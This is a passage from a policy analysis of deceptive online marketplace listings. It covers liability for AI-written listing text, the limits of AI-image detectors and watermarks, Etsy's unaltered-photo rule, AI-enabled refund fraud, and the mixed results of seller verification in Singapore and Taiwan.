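An American marketplace would probably keep its immunity. The closest precedent is *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), in which dishonest locksmiths published false addresses and search engines displayed them as pins on a map. A federal appeals court in Washington held that the pins were still the locksmiths' information in another form. An AI tool that rewrites the robe seller's claims in better prose does much the same. A marketplace would be at greater risk if its tool pressed sellers for a false claim, for instance by refusing to finish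 a listing until the seller entered a doctor's recommendation. Roommates.com lost part of its immunity because it required users to answer questions about matters such as their sex and whether they had children.

A European marketplace is more exposed to liability, because polishing an offer looks very much like optimising it. But even without the exemption, it would be liable only if it had broken some other rule, and until buyers start receiving blankets instead of the robe, it has little reason to doubt that the robe exists.

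### The seller types true facts and the tool adds a false one

An honest seller of unheated robes types "red fleece robe, one size" into the marketplace's listing tool. The tool adds that the robe is heated, perhaps because many similar listings include that claim, and the seller approves the draft without noticing. The tool generated the false statement and the seller published it, so a court could reasonably hold both the marketplace and the seller responsible.

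The added word "heated" resembles the deleted "not" in the *Roommates.com* example, so an American marketplace would probably have no immunity for it. The seller would still be liable, because the FTC Act bans deceptive practices regardless of intent. In the EU, the marketplace would have trouble describing the word as information the seller provided.

The marketplaces' best reply is that sellers review and accept the text. The seller knows the robe and can edit the draft, and even Morton, a critic of eBay, acknowledges that its tools for writing descriptions are voluntary. The reply is a good one in this case, because someone who sells robes should notice that a listing promises a heating element.

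Blaming the seller for approving an AI-written claim is less convincing when the seller cannot judge the claim. A reseller may not know whether a charger passed a particular safety test. Large catalogues also take a long time to check. Mochi Kids, a children's clothing shop whose goods appeared on Buy for Me, has about 4,000 products, and checking one AI-written page a minute would take 67 hours. A marketplace could cut that time sharply by highlighting each fact that the seller had not supplied. If the seller then approved a false one, such as "heated", most of the blame would be the seller's.

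Some tools apply changes to a listing unless the seller objects. A manufacturer who posts on Amazon's seller forum as Seller_HwaQlgFnhSuGS complained in *AI Listing Updates* that Amazon's AI would keep "enriching" the firm's listings unless it disagreed. To reject a minor change, the firm had to download a report, write an explanation and upload the file again. An American seller complained in *New AI-generat Product Attribute Enrichment* that the suggested changes were nonsense and took effect unless sellers corrected them one by one. Two complaints don't show how common these problems are, but the design they describe matters legally because a change can take effect without the seller having reviewed it.

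### The marketplace publishes without asking the seller

Nobody at Burzio's shop saw the Buy for Me listing before customers did. The shop had no Amazon account, and when Burzio called for help, a representative suggested opening one for $39 a month. If the listing advertised a ball that the shop had never offered, Amazon made the false statement. The same goes for eBay and the altered collar, although the garment and the rest of the listing were the seller's.

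Amazon could answer that the information came from the shops' own websites. That would be a fair defence if its software had accurately copied a shop's mistake, because the information would be the shop's and not Amazon's. The defence doesn't explain the trousers, because Chua has never sold any. An American court applying the *Roommates.com* test should find that Section 230 does not cover an error that Amazon's software introduced.

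European buyers would have a clearer claim. The marketplace would be making its own statement in the course of trade, so EU rules on misleading commercial practices would apply to it directly. Since 2022, those rules have entitled consumers to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction. The marketplace would also be using AI to make the picture, so the AI Act would require it to label a realistic but misleading one. eBay's label might satisfy that duty, but the collar in the picture would still be wrong.

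The argument that sellers review and accept the text fails here because these shops never reviewed it. Amazon let them opt out, but a shop can do that only after discovering that the listing exists. Chua found out from odd orders, and the owner of Mochi Kids found out from Chua's video. Terms of service don't replace review either. Under Shopee's AI terms, anyone who uses its AI tools or interacts with AI-generated content on the site accepts the terms. Such a clause might settle whether Shopee or a seller bears a loss, but it isn't evidence that anybody compared the video with the book.

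A buyer who receives a garment with a different collar from the one in the listing will seek a refund because it was not as described, and the marketplace will record the complaint against the seller. If it treats a cluster of such returns as a sign of fraud, which would be sensible with the fleece blankets, it could suspend an honest seller for a mistake the marketplace's own software made.

A seller may be unable to prove that the marketplace's AI wrote a misleading claim. Morton points out that eBay may show AI content to some buyers and not others, so a seller cannot tell what a particular customer read. Only the marketplace can save each version and record who or what wrote each part. If it hasn't done so, it should pay for the refund itself and leave the complaint off the seller's record.

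## Whether a false listing can be recognised before a sale

A duty to screen listings is useful only if somebody can tell a false listing from an honest one, preferably before a buyer pays. With a copied brand, the marketplace can compare the listing with the genuine product. For the heated robe, it has to look for weaker clues, such as traces of AI in the pictures, the seller's evidence that the robe exists, or complaints from shoppers. Each clue helps with some deceptions, but none is reliable enough on its own to justify removing a listing.

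### How image detectors work

A detector is software that estimates whether an AI model made a picture. *OmniAID* (2025) compares two families of detectors. Older detectors look for a generator's fingerprint, the slight regularities it leaves in the fine detail of its pictures. Newer ones build on a large vision model, already trained on a huge collection of images, to separate real pictures from generated ones.

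Each generator leaves its own fingerprint, so a detector trained on one may miss pictures from another. In one test, researchers trained several detectors on pictures from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of them, a fingerprint detector called F3Net, was right 99.9% of the time on that generator and 50.1% of the time on Midjourney, which is no better than guessing. A fraudulent seller can use any generator, including a newly released one.

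The newer approach does much better. *SSAFE* (2026) describes a detector trained on only 10,000 carefully chosen images and tested on pictures from 28 recent generators and on real photographs from smartphones and stock photo sites. It correctly passed 98.3% of the real photographs. It caught 94.2% of the pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and at least 98% of those from several versions of Stable Diffusion. The choice of training pictures mattered more than their number. When trained on 288,000 images from just two generators, the detector caught only 72.7% of the GPT-Image-1 pictures.

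Those are excellent results, but the real photographs were clean and high-resolution, and pictures on a shopping site are often neither. Xia, Lin and colleagues (2025), engineers at Alibaba's marketplaces Taobao and Tmall, write in *MIRAGE* that detectors which do well in the laboratory fail on pictures in circulation, because people combine several generators and then edit the results. They built a harder test, on which their own detector led its rivals by 5%, a modest lead for a company with so many product pictures to learn from.

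### Compression, resizing and small edits

Sellers and websites usually save pictures as JPEG files, which are smaller because they discard fine detail. *DailyBench* (2026) explains that this removes many of the traces detectors rely on. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) measured how much accuracy five detectors lost, including the paper's own detector, CuRe. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of real pictures passed and the share of AI pictures caught. Guessing would score 50%.

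| Detector | JPEG quality 100 | Quality 50 | Quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuRe | 92.8% | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 81.9% | 74.7% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 74.2% | 70.5% |
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 70.6% | 64.8% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 67.7% | 64.7% |

CuRe's steady scores suggest that better engineering can partly overcome the effects of compression. However, the researchers tested one change at a time, whereas a screenshot both resizes a picture and saves it again. Results also vary by generator. The detector in *DailyBench* was right 74% of the time on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 at quality 50, and 85% of the time on those from Z-Image, another recent model.

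Shopping pictures often contain writing, such as a price or a list of features. *TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on such pictures from GPT-Image-2, including commercial posters, and found that JPEG compression hurt the best detector more than any other processing. The generated pictures in that collection were PNGs, while some of the real ones were JPEGs. A detector trained on such a mixture could learn to recognise the file type instead of signs of AI generation.

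Compression also causes false alarms. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports how often each detector mistook degraded real photographs for generated ones, and concludes that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors perform on pictures in circulation. The paper recommends combining detectors that fail in different ways. A marketplace should run the detector on the file the seller uploads, before its own software shrinks it, though the seller may already have compressed the picture heavily.

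Small edits are harder to detect. When an AI tool replaces one part of a photograph, it usually re-encodes the rest as well, leaving faint traces throughout. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested whether detectors depend on those traces. The researchers took 30,000 real photographs, had AI redraw a region that typically covered about 4% of the picture, and then restored the original pixels everywhere else. They concluded that detectors do rely on the traces, which suggests that a picture with only a small AI-made region can escape detection. Pictures of embellished products are often of this kind. The collar that eBay's software apparently altered in a seller's photograph was inaccurate but took up only a small area.

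### What happens to provenance marks

A provenance mark involves less guesswork, because the generator provider adds it when its tool makes the picture. Signed metadata, such as the Content Credentials that Adobe and some camera makers support, is a record inside the file of how the picture was made. Its cryptographic signature lets anyone check whether the record or the picture has changed since signing. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a faint pattern in the pixels that people cannot see but the provider's software can detect.

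Signed metadata is hard to forge, but it can easily be lost. A screenshot creates a new file without the metadata, and many websites strip it when they resize an upload. Editing the picture breaks the signature unless the editing software adds a new one. A watermark lasts longer because it is part of the image, and it is designed to survive ordinary compression, cropping and screenshots. Heavy processing can still weaken it, and a seller can have a second AI model redraw the picture without the watermark. A marketplace may also need separate software to detect each provider's watermark.

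A valid mark is therefore strong evidence that AI made or altered a picture, but a missing mark is only weak evidence that it didn't, because fraudsters can remove marks or use a downloaded model that never adds them. Sellers who leave marks in place will mostly be honest or careless. If marketplaces penalised marked pictures, honest sellers would have a reason to remove the marks too.

It is unclear how many of the marks that identify AI-generated pictures survive a typical upload to a shopping site. A marketplace could find out in a day by uploading a few hundred marked pictures and checking which marks remain. The marking laws in the EU, California and China will do little for shoppers until somebody runs this test.

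### AI-made pictures of real goods

Even a perfect detector would show only that AI made the picture, not that the listing is false. Honest sellers have good reasons to use AI, including marketplaces' own rules. Amazon's rules call for the main picture to be a photograph of the actual product on a pure white background, and Dougal_Amazon repeated the background rule to sellers for 2026 in *Product Photography Standards*. Few people who sell from home own a photo studio, so many use software to remove the background.

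AI can also produce the whole main image without misleading anyone. *CommerceGen-Studio* (2026) presents a system for doing so and tests it on 400 real cases from live search results. Another AI model compares each picture with a photograph of the product and gives it scores from 0 to 10, one of which covers whether the product's identity, structure, colour and key features match. Buyers care about that match, and a marketplace could check it too if it had a trustworthy photograph, but the robe seller would supply a generated one.

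Real photographs can also mislead buyers. One buyer paid $4.38 on Etsy for plans to build a picnic table and received instructions for a different table that were free elsewhere. The listing's photograph showed a real table made by another company, Dan's Outdoor Furniture, which had never given the seller permission to use the photograph, according to Sataua (2026), in *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy’s handmade promise*. It is unclear whether AI was used in the listing. An image detector would probably have correctly identified the photograph as real.

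### How many flags would be right

The earlier example of a screening duty assumed that 1% of listings are deceptive, and that software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. That false-alarm rate is close to the 1.7% of real photographs that the detector in *SSAFE* got wrong. On a marketplace with 10 million listings, the flags would divide like this:

| | Listings | Flagged |
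|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Honest | 9,900,000 | 198,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 288,000 |

If 1% of listings are deceptive, only about 31% of the flags are right, because honest listings outnumber deceptive ones by 99 to 1. Nobody has measured the actual share, and the result depends heavily on it. About 70% of the flags would be right if the share were 5%, but only about 4% if it were 0.1%.

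The example also generously assumes that the detector can detect deception, whereas an image detector only detects AI-generated images. Resemble AI found AI media in one of every 11 ad files from brands on Facebook and Instagram. If the same share of honest listings had AI-made pictures, and every deceptive listing did, even a flawless AI detector would flag 900,000 honest listings along with all 100,000 deceptive ones. Nine in ten flags would therefore fall on honest sellers.

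The flags are still useful, because a listing with a 31% chance of being deceptive deserves far more attention than one with a 1% chance. But checking 288,000 flags at five minutes each would take 24,000 hours. It makes more sense to ask flagged sellers for something that an honest seller can easily provide.

### Etsy's demand for an unaltered photograph

On 22 October 2026, Etsy announced that most listings must include at least one unaltered photograph of the actual item against a real background. Rijo (2026), in *Etsy forces sellers to show one unaltered photo in every listing*, reports that other pictures may still be AI-made if they accurately represent what the buyer will get. Etsy also banned AI-written patterns and recipes, and listings that bots generate without human involvement. A crochet pattern must now come with a photograph of something a person made by following it.

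Requiring a plain photograph of the goods avoids the main problem with image detectors, because Etsy does not have to decide whether AI made the attractive picture at the top of the page. Only a shop that has the robe can honestly supply the photograph, and taking it requires about a minute. Buyers can also compare the photograph with the attractive picture. This could be most useful against embellished products, where the seller has the dress but the attractive picture misrepresents details such as its hemline.

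Etsy does not let sellers crop, straighten or brighten the required photograph, according to Morton (2026) in *Etsy Bans AI-Generated Patterns, Tightens Listing Photo Rules*. Morton notes that Etsy has not explained how it will distinguish deliberate edits from cameras' automatic processing. A phone may sharpen and brighten every picture it takes, so an honest seller could break the rule without editing anything. Someone who also sells on Amazon needs a photograph with a white background there and one with a real background on Etsy.

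Radar Digital's *Etsy requires real photos and updates rules for AI in listings* (2026) describes two exceptions to the real-photo rule. Sellers who print their own designs on standard T-shirts or mugs may use mock-up pictures, and those who make goods to order may show earlier pieces. Both are reasonable, though a fraudster could claim either.

A seller who wants to cheat has at least three ways to do it:

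- **Generate the plain photograph too.** An AI model can draw a robe on an unmade bed in poor light. Etsy would then need a detector after all, although it could at least insist on the original file.
- **Take someone else's.** The picnic table seller did this with a real photograph. Searching for earlier copies of the picture would catch many such cases, but not a private photograph that the seller had bought from someone.
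- **Buy one robe.** The seller photographs it and then ships blankets. If the robe cost $40, it would barely reduce the $6,600 profit in the earlier example.

Etsy could make cheating harder by asking for new pictures on demand, such as a short video of the robe, filmed from several sides, beside a random code it sends the seller. According to its *Our House Rules*, Etsy already reserves the right to request extra photographs of vintage items. A seller without a robe would have to buy one or forge a consistent video, which takes more work than forging a still picture, though forging video gets easier each year. Etsy could spare nearly all other sellers by asking only those whose listings a detector had flagged. The video would prove only that one of the 220 robes exists.

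Etsy has barely begun to enforce its new requirements. It has nearly six million sellers, and its announcement did not give a start date or specify penalties for individual violations. The company says it will remove more listings in the coming months as its detection tools improve. Radar Digital reports that, until then, Etsy will use reports of AI misuse to improve its systems and will not automatically punish the sellers. Etsy may still remove listings that break the rules, and a seller may have to refund a buyer who receives an item materially different from the listing.

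Etsy's record is a reason for caution. Under the July 2024 version of its *Listing Image Requirements*, sellers already had to use their own photographs of the actual product, with some exceptions, and not renderings or stock photos. Sellers kept complaining about misleading AI pictures, including pictures of crocheted toys that could not be made from the pattern on sale. The picnic table listing was still on the site about a year and a half after the purchase, although the buyer said they had tried to alert Etsy. Andrei Hagiu, a business professor at Boston University, told Sataua that finding out how someone made a product or image is costly and that enforcement "will inevitably be imperfect".

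Wahba (2026) reports in *Etsy’s new CEO cracks down on AI listings* that Etsy's number of active buyers rose in the latest quarter for the first time in two years. The rule cannot explain that increase, because Etsy announced the rule after the quarter ended.

### How well shoppers judge pictures

Perhaps shoppers can warn each other if software struggles to recognise false listings. The main evidence is a survey of 4,000 adults conducted by Auros, whose American results suggested that people often mistake real products for invented ones. Auros calls itself "the human network behind AI", so it has a commercial interest in showing that companies need human opinions. Dynamic Business' *Why that 'perfect' product photo might be costing shoppers trust* gives the results for three of the six images shown, all of real products.

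| Real product in the picture | Recognised it as real | Thought AI had invented it |
|---|---|---|
| Bedsheet | 37% | 40% |
| Coffee mug shaped like a car engine, enhanced with AI | 20% | 62% |
| Rug with a 3D waterfall design, enhanced with AI | 8% | 74% |

Six pictures are too few to measure anyone's skill, and a waterfall rug is an unusual product, but the direction of the mistakes is still informative. These people had become suspicious, often of goods that a seller could actually deliver. Only 34% of the Australians in the sample felt confident they could tell a real product from an AI-generated one.

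Many active Etsy buyers report that they cannot tell which items involve AI, and the company lists this among the three main reasons they do not shop there more often.

A report that a listing "looks like AI" is therefore weak evidence, and Etsy is right not to punish sellers automatically because of such reports. Training its detection tools on them is also risky. If most people report the waterfall rug as invented, software trained on their reports will start to flag real rugs. Etsy should check a sample of the reported goods before it treats the reports as correct.

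### Complaints, returns and faked damage

A complaint after delivery comes too late to prevent that sale, but the buyer is judging the goods rather than suspecting a picture. Generative AI has also made such complaints easier to fake.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed 29 people who had dealt with refund fraud as merchants, marketplace workers or both. Most had worked on Taobao, Pinduoduo or Douyin. They described buyers who used AI or editing software to alter photographs, adding mould to a durian, cracks to the edge of a shoe or a clean break to a plastic phone case. Some buyers turned a red item pink and claimed the seller had sent the wrong colour. An honest buyer of a dress that had been embellished in its listing would make the same complaint with the same kind of evidence.

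The fraud is profitable because many Chinese marketplaces allow "refund only" claims, which let the buyer keep the goods. One marketplace worker said that appeals for less than 20 yuan, about $3, are basically approved directly. Chatbots that handle disputes can mistake an AI-generated picture for proof of a defect, and the refund may go out before the merchant sees anything. One merchant found that somebody had used the same doctored photograph to claim money from four shops. Other merchants said buyers had threatened to post the fake pictures as bad reviews.

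Merchants ask buyers for more photographs or a video from several angles, because a fake often looks wrong from another side. They also examine the data a phone stores with each picture, search for earlier copies, and consult other merchants in group chats. These checks catch careless fraudsters, but they have limits. One merchant said that buyers mostly refuse to film themselves opening a parcel. A search finds no earlier copy of a newly generated picture, and merchants said that their AI checking tools were becoming less effective. Even when a merchant has proof, marketplaces usually side with the buyer, and for a cheap item the proof can cost more than the refund.

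The study is small and includes no buyers, so it cannot show how many complaints are false. Merchants also have a motive to blame customers for bad goods. But the examples are specific, and people from the marketplaces described much the same tricks as the merchants did.

Ten complaint photographs of the same fleece blanket are weaker proof now that a rival could produce all ten with an AI model. A marketplace can still compare the complaints. Real buyers would photograph the blanket in different rooms, and their accounts would have separate addresses and histories. One marketplace worker noticed fraud because too many claims showed identical flaws. A rival could forge ten convincing rooms but would also need to make ten purchases.

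Physical returns are harder to fake than photographs. The marketplace could ask three buyers who complain to return the blanket, and pay the postage. This would cost $24 at $8 a parcel, compared with the $8,800 buyers had paid for robes by day 22. The merchants in the study reported that some buyers returned a counterfeit in place of the real item, so one return proves little, but three matching blankets from unconnected buyers would be hard to arrange.

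The number of complaints also helps identify deceptive sellers. Suppose 5% of an honest shop's buyers say the goods don't match the listing, while a third of the robe buyers do. If the marketplace acted after four such complaints among the first 20 deliveries, it would catch about 94% of sellers like the robe seller and wrongly stop about 1.6% of honest ones. Applying this test to every listing would create the same base-rate problem as the detector. If the marketplace used it only on the 288,000 listings the detector had already flagged, it would pick out about 84,600 deceptive listings and 3,200 honest ones, so roughly 96% of the listings it picked out would be deceptive.

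That figure assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes and that all deceptive sellers behave like the robe seller. If only 15% of buyers complained, as they might about an embellished dress, the complaint test would catch about 35% of such sellers. It would catch hardly any invented sellers, whose buyers seldom learn that they were deceived. The combined tests also give a result only after the first 20 parcels, by which time more than 200 people have ordered the robe.

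## Whether seller verification reduces fraud

Seller verification could stop fraud sooner than buyers' complaints do, if it keeps banned sellers from returning under new names. In Rahman and Sultana's Bangladeshi study, 42 buyers said that sellers' changing identities made scams very hard to avoid. An online group's administrator had warned members about a Facebook page that took advance payments for handbags it never delivered. A few months later, the administrator saw similar complaints about purses from a different page.

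Singapore and Taiwan have come closest to testing verification in practice. Neither ran a controlled experiment, in which a marketplace verifies some sellers but not similar ones, so other causes may explain part of every result.

### Singapore's staged rule

Singapore's E-Commerce Code took effect on 26 June 2024. It applies to Carousell, a marketplace where many people sell second-hand goods, and to Facebook Marketplace, advertisements and Pages. The Code requires these services to verify people who sell or advertise goods against government records, and to offer buyers a payment option that releases the money only after delivery.

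The government introduced the checks in stages, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Assessment of Carousell’s and Meta’s Enhanced Verification Measures* (2025). Each service first checked selected sellers or advertisers for six months, and would have to check all of them if reported scams didn't fall significantly. Carousell asks sellers to verify themselves through Singpass, the national digital identity, when their behaviour resembles a known scam pattern or they break its rules, and a forged picture of a passport would not pass that check.

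| Service | Months compared, 2024 | Change in reported scams | Decision in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Marketplace | May to November | Down about 55% | Continue checking selected sellers only |
| Carousell | June to December | Down about 11% | Extend the trial by six months |
| Facebook advertisements | June to December | Up about 12% | Accept Meta's plan to verify all advertisers by the end of June 2025 |

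The result for Facebook advertisements is the least informative. Meta, which owns Facebook, checked only advertisers, but the police figures also include unpaid posts. Scams by people Meta never had to check could have caused the whole increase.

The 55% fall on Marketplace is more impressive, but Facebook also added scam warnings to Marketplace and its chats, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *E-Commerce Marketplace Transaction Safety Ratings 2025* (2025). The comparison also starts in late spring and ends just before Christmas, when people shop differently. Some of the fall may also reflect scams moving to Facebook Pages, which the government had exempted for the time being and where the ministry found a significant proportion of e-commerce scams.

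Scams also fell on messaging services, where nobody checked sellers. ScamShield's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) reports that scams in which the first contact came through an online shopping site fell 34%, from 2,922 in the first half of 2024 to 1,915 in the same period of 2025. Those that began on messaging services fell 44%, from 8,358 to 4,670. Police work, bank controls and public warnings probably caused some of the decline on shopping sites too.

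Marketplaces that verify every seller have better scam records. Shopee's reported scams fell by 65%, from 311 in 2022 to 109 in 2023, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *E-commerce Marketplace Transaction Safety Ratings 2024* (2024). Scams of all kinds in Singapore rose sharply over roughly the same period. The ministry's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Number of E-Commerce Scams per Month* also reported negligible numbers on Amazon and Qoo10. But these marketplaces had adopted all of the ministry's recommended safety features, including secure payment, so it is unclear how much the identity checks contributed. The comparison still favours checking every seller over checking only those who already look suspicious.

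### How offenders used verified accounts

Carousell's extended trial gave a worse result. E-commerce scams on the platform rose about 9%, from 470 in the second quarter of 2024 to 513 in the second quarter of 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Enhanced Verification Measures by Carousell Under the E-Commerce Code* (2025). This comparison is better than the earlier one because it uses the same months of the year before and after the trial began.

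Over the same period, all scams on Carousell fell from 1,125 to 720. Excluding e-commerce cases, they fell 68%, from 655 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. The checks may have discouraged people who used Carousell for other frauds, such as fake job offers, but scams of all kinds were also falling nationally. For a buyer of goods, the 9% rise in e-commerce scams matters more.

Police investigations found that scammers were increasingly using accounts that had passed the Singpass check. They got them in three ways:

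- They took over verified accounts, for example by tricking the owners into revealing their login details.
- They paid Carousell users to hand over verified accounts.
- They used stolen or purchased Singpass credentials to verify accounts of their own.

Police have since made arrests over the supply of Singpass credentials. AsiaOne's *17-year-old girl among 5 arrested over Singpass job scam scheme* (2026) reports that 26 people complained between March and May 2026 after answering job advertisements on Carousell. Police allege that a syndicate fraudulently obtained the victims' Singpass accounts. The Singapore Police Force's *Police & GovTech Intervention Dismantle Singpass Compromise Scheme* (2026) describes two more arrests in August over a separate scheme that compromised the accounts of citizens and work permit holders.

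A borrowed verified account can be worse than an unverified one because buyers trust it more. In October 2026, Lianhe Zaobao's *Singpass认证卖家一再爽约 学生二手平台买手机失订金报警* described a student who tried to buy an iPhone on Carousell from a seller whose Singpass-verified account looked credible. The student paid a S$100 deposit, but the seller repeatedly postponed the handover. The student got neither the phone nor the money back and went to the police.

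The ministry had warned that it might make Carousell verify all sellers by October 2025. In November it instead announced that, by 31 January 2026, Carousell would add more secure logins (such as passkeys and biometrics), suspend accounts that owners had handed to scammers, and blacklist Singpass credentials linked to a suspended scam account so that they couldn't be used to verify a new one. The blacklist would probably be the most useful against a seller who keeps opening shops.

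These safeguards have not yet brought down the number of scams. Scams of all kinds on Carousell rose 17.1%, from 1,328 in the first half of 2025 to 1,555 in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Carousell was the only service covered by the Online Criminal Harms Act, the law behind the Code, to record an increase. Across Singapore, e-commerce scams rose 19.3%, from 3,240 to 3,865, while scams overall fell 14.4%.

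Pokémon trading cards account for more than half of the national rise in e-commerce scams. Cases involving them increased from 279 to 605, or 326 of the 625 additional cases. Without them, the national increase would have been about 10%. ScamShield's *E-Commerce Scams Situation Report (ESSR) 1H 2026* (2026) attributes the surge largely to pre-orders, in which buyers paid a deposit or the full price for cards that the seller promised to deliver months later. A seller with a borrowed identity can collect a lot of money before the first buyer has any reason to complain.

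The payment-protection rule was designed for this kind of fraud, but the ministry waived it so that the services could concentrate on verification, and kept the waiver when it reviewed the trials in March 2025. Singapore therefore tested identity checks largely on their own, and events in the second quarter of 2025 showed how a determined fraudster could get round them. ScamShield now advises buyers to choose sites that verify sellers and hold the money until delivery. That is sensible, but it leaves buyers to find the protection that the Code was supposed to provide. A protected payment option would also help only if buyers used it, and scammers often persuade them to transfer money directly.

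### New offences for people who lend their accounts

In September 2026, Singapore's parliament made it a crime to supply an online account, or personal details to open one, to someone who will use it for an unlawful purpose (Sun, 2026, *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*). Individuals face up to three years in prison, a fine of up to S$10,000, or both, and courts can also order caning in some scam cases.

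Proving what an account lender knew is difficult. Goh (2026), a junior minister, told parliament in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* that people who supply accounts often say they did it for the money and didn't understand the consequences. The law therefore presumes that they knew of the unlawful purpose if they were paid, or if they didn't take reasonable steps to find out who wanted the account and why. Someone who sets up an account for a parent's everyday use would have a defence.

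The new offences could raise the price of a borrowed identity, because lenders will want more money to take a bigger risk. But they cover only accounts on designated services, which the Ministry of Home Affairs' *First reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) lists as Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, TikTok, Carousell, Google and Apple. They do not cover lending someone a seller account on Shopee or Amazon.

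The law also raises the maximum penalty for a service that breaks its anti-scam duties to S$10 million per instance. The police had already replaced the 2024 Code with a stricter one, issued on 17 August (Lam and Peh, 2026, *New and Enhanced Codes of Practice Issued*). Results for the second half of 2026 will be the first to reflect either change.

### Taiwan's rule for advertisers

A 2023 law in Taiwan required social media companies to verify people who advertised financial products, after a sharp rise in advertisements for investment scams. Regulators extended the requirement to all advertisers the following year. The most detailed account of what happened comes from a Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management, that drew on internal Meta documents.

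According to those documents, Meta first asked for more time, and the regulators agreed but were not satisfied with what followed. They then told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement it ran. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta verified its advertisers before the deadline.

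Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter regulation over the past year had reduced investment scam ads by 96% and impersonation ads by 94%. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in places that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore.

Both estimates may be right because they measure different things. Meta estimated the immediate effect of verification on scam advertisements. The ministry reported changes in two types of scam over a longer period, during which Taiwan did much more than require verification:

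- It built an AI system to scan advertisements on Meta's sites.
- It opened a portal where citizens could report fraudulent advertisements.
- It set up partnerships with companies to detect scams.
- It fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations in 2025.

Meta's figure is the better guide to the effect of identity checks alone, although Meta had an interest in a low estimate because it was resisting such rules elsewhere, and the ministry had an interest in a high one. Meta also found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that difference were entirely due to verification, checking everyone would halve problematic advertising from unverified advertisers and leave the amount from verified ones unchanged. But some of the difference must come from which advertisers volunteer for a check.

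Scam advertisements are also hard to count. Japanese regulators used Meta's public Ad Library, a searchable database of its advertisements, as a simple test of how well the company controlled fraud. Meta's staff worked out which words the regulators were likely to search for, ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. This removed real scams, but it also made the search results look cleaner than the rest of the site. Reuters reported that Meta used the tactic in several other markets, but did not name Taiwan among them. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams on Meta's sites. Regulators that measure their own success with such searches should draw a random sample of advertisements instead.

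Su (2026) reports in *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告* that Meta removed more than 3.1 million scam advertisements in Taiwan and disabled more than 40,000 advertising accounts between January and mid-July 2026. These figures count only what Meta caught, so they can't show whether the total number of scam advertisements rose or fell. They do show that fraudsters kept trying and that verification left many for other controls to catch.

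Taiwanese politicians also disagree about whether the rule is tough enough. Opposition lawmakers said in September 2026 that fraud had cost the public NT$164.3 billion (roughly $5 billion) in two years and that nine in ten scam advertisements came from Meta's sites, according to SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. They put the average fine at NT$31,000 a case (about $1,000), far below the $180,000 that had persuaded Meta to comply. In August the authorities imposed two larger fines of NT$5 million each, one of them over the disclosure of AI-generated or deepfake images of people in advertisements. Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99% of cases within the time limit, SETN reported.

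### Blocked advertisements moved to other countries

Advertisers on Meta can target several countries at once, and if one becomes unavailable, the system spends the budget in the others. When Taiwan blocked an unverified advertiser, Meta therefore showed the same ads more often in other countries. A Meta document from March 2025 said that the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move in the same way. Staff concluded that unless the company enforced verification globally, it would mostly be moving scams from one country to another.

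The displacement of scam advertisements to other countries greatly weakens the case for treating Taiwan's figures as a net reduction in fraud. For example, if Taiwan blocked 1,000 showings of a scam advertisement and Meta displayed 800 of them in Malaysia and Brazil instead, Taiwan would record a drop of 1,000, but the worldwide total would fall by only 200. Reuters does not give the actual proportion displaced, only that Meta recovered much of the lost revenue.

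Other governments now have a reason to act as well. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's handling of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram breached the Digital Services Act, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta could face a large fine if it doesn't change its system.

Scams may also move between services within a country. In Singapore, scam cases on TikTok more than doubled in the first half of 2025 while scams overall fell by 26%, according to ScamShield. Fraudsters could have moved there because other services had become stricter, but TikTok was also growing as a place to shop. Cases on TikTok then fell by 16.2% in the first half of 2026.

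A marketplace can limit displacement more easily than an advertising service can, because when a seller fails a check, it can remove the seller's listings in every country where it operates. It has less control over a seller who moves to a competitor, so a rule that covers only the largest marketplaces would lose part of its effect.

### What verification costs

Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion. Blocking those who remained unverified could also cost it up to 4.8% of its revenue, or $7.9 billion a year based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Reuters had earlier reported that advertisements Meta considered high-risk brought in up to $7 billion a year, so much of the lost revenue might come from fraud.

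The documents also show that Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, which Meta staff considered too expensive. Google announced in 2020 that it would verify all its advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them.

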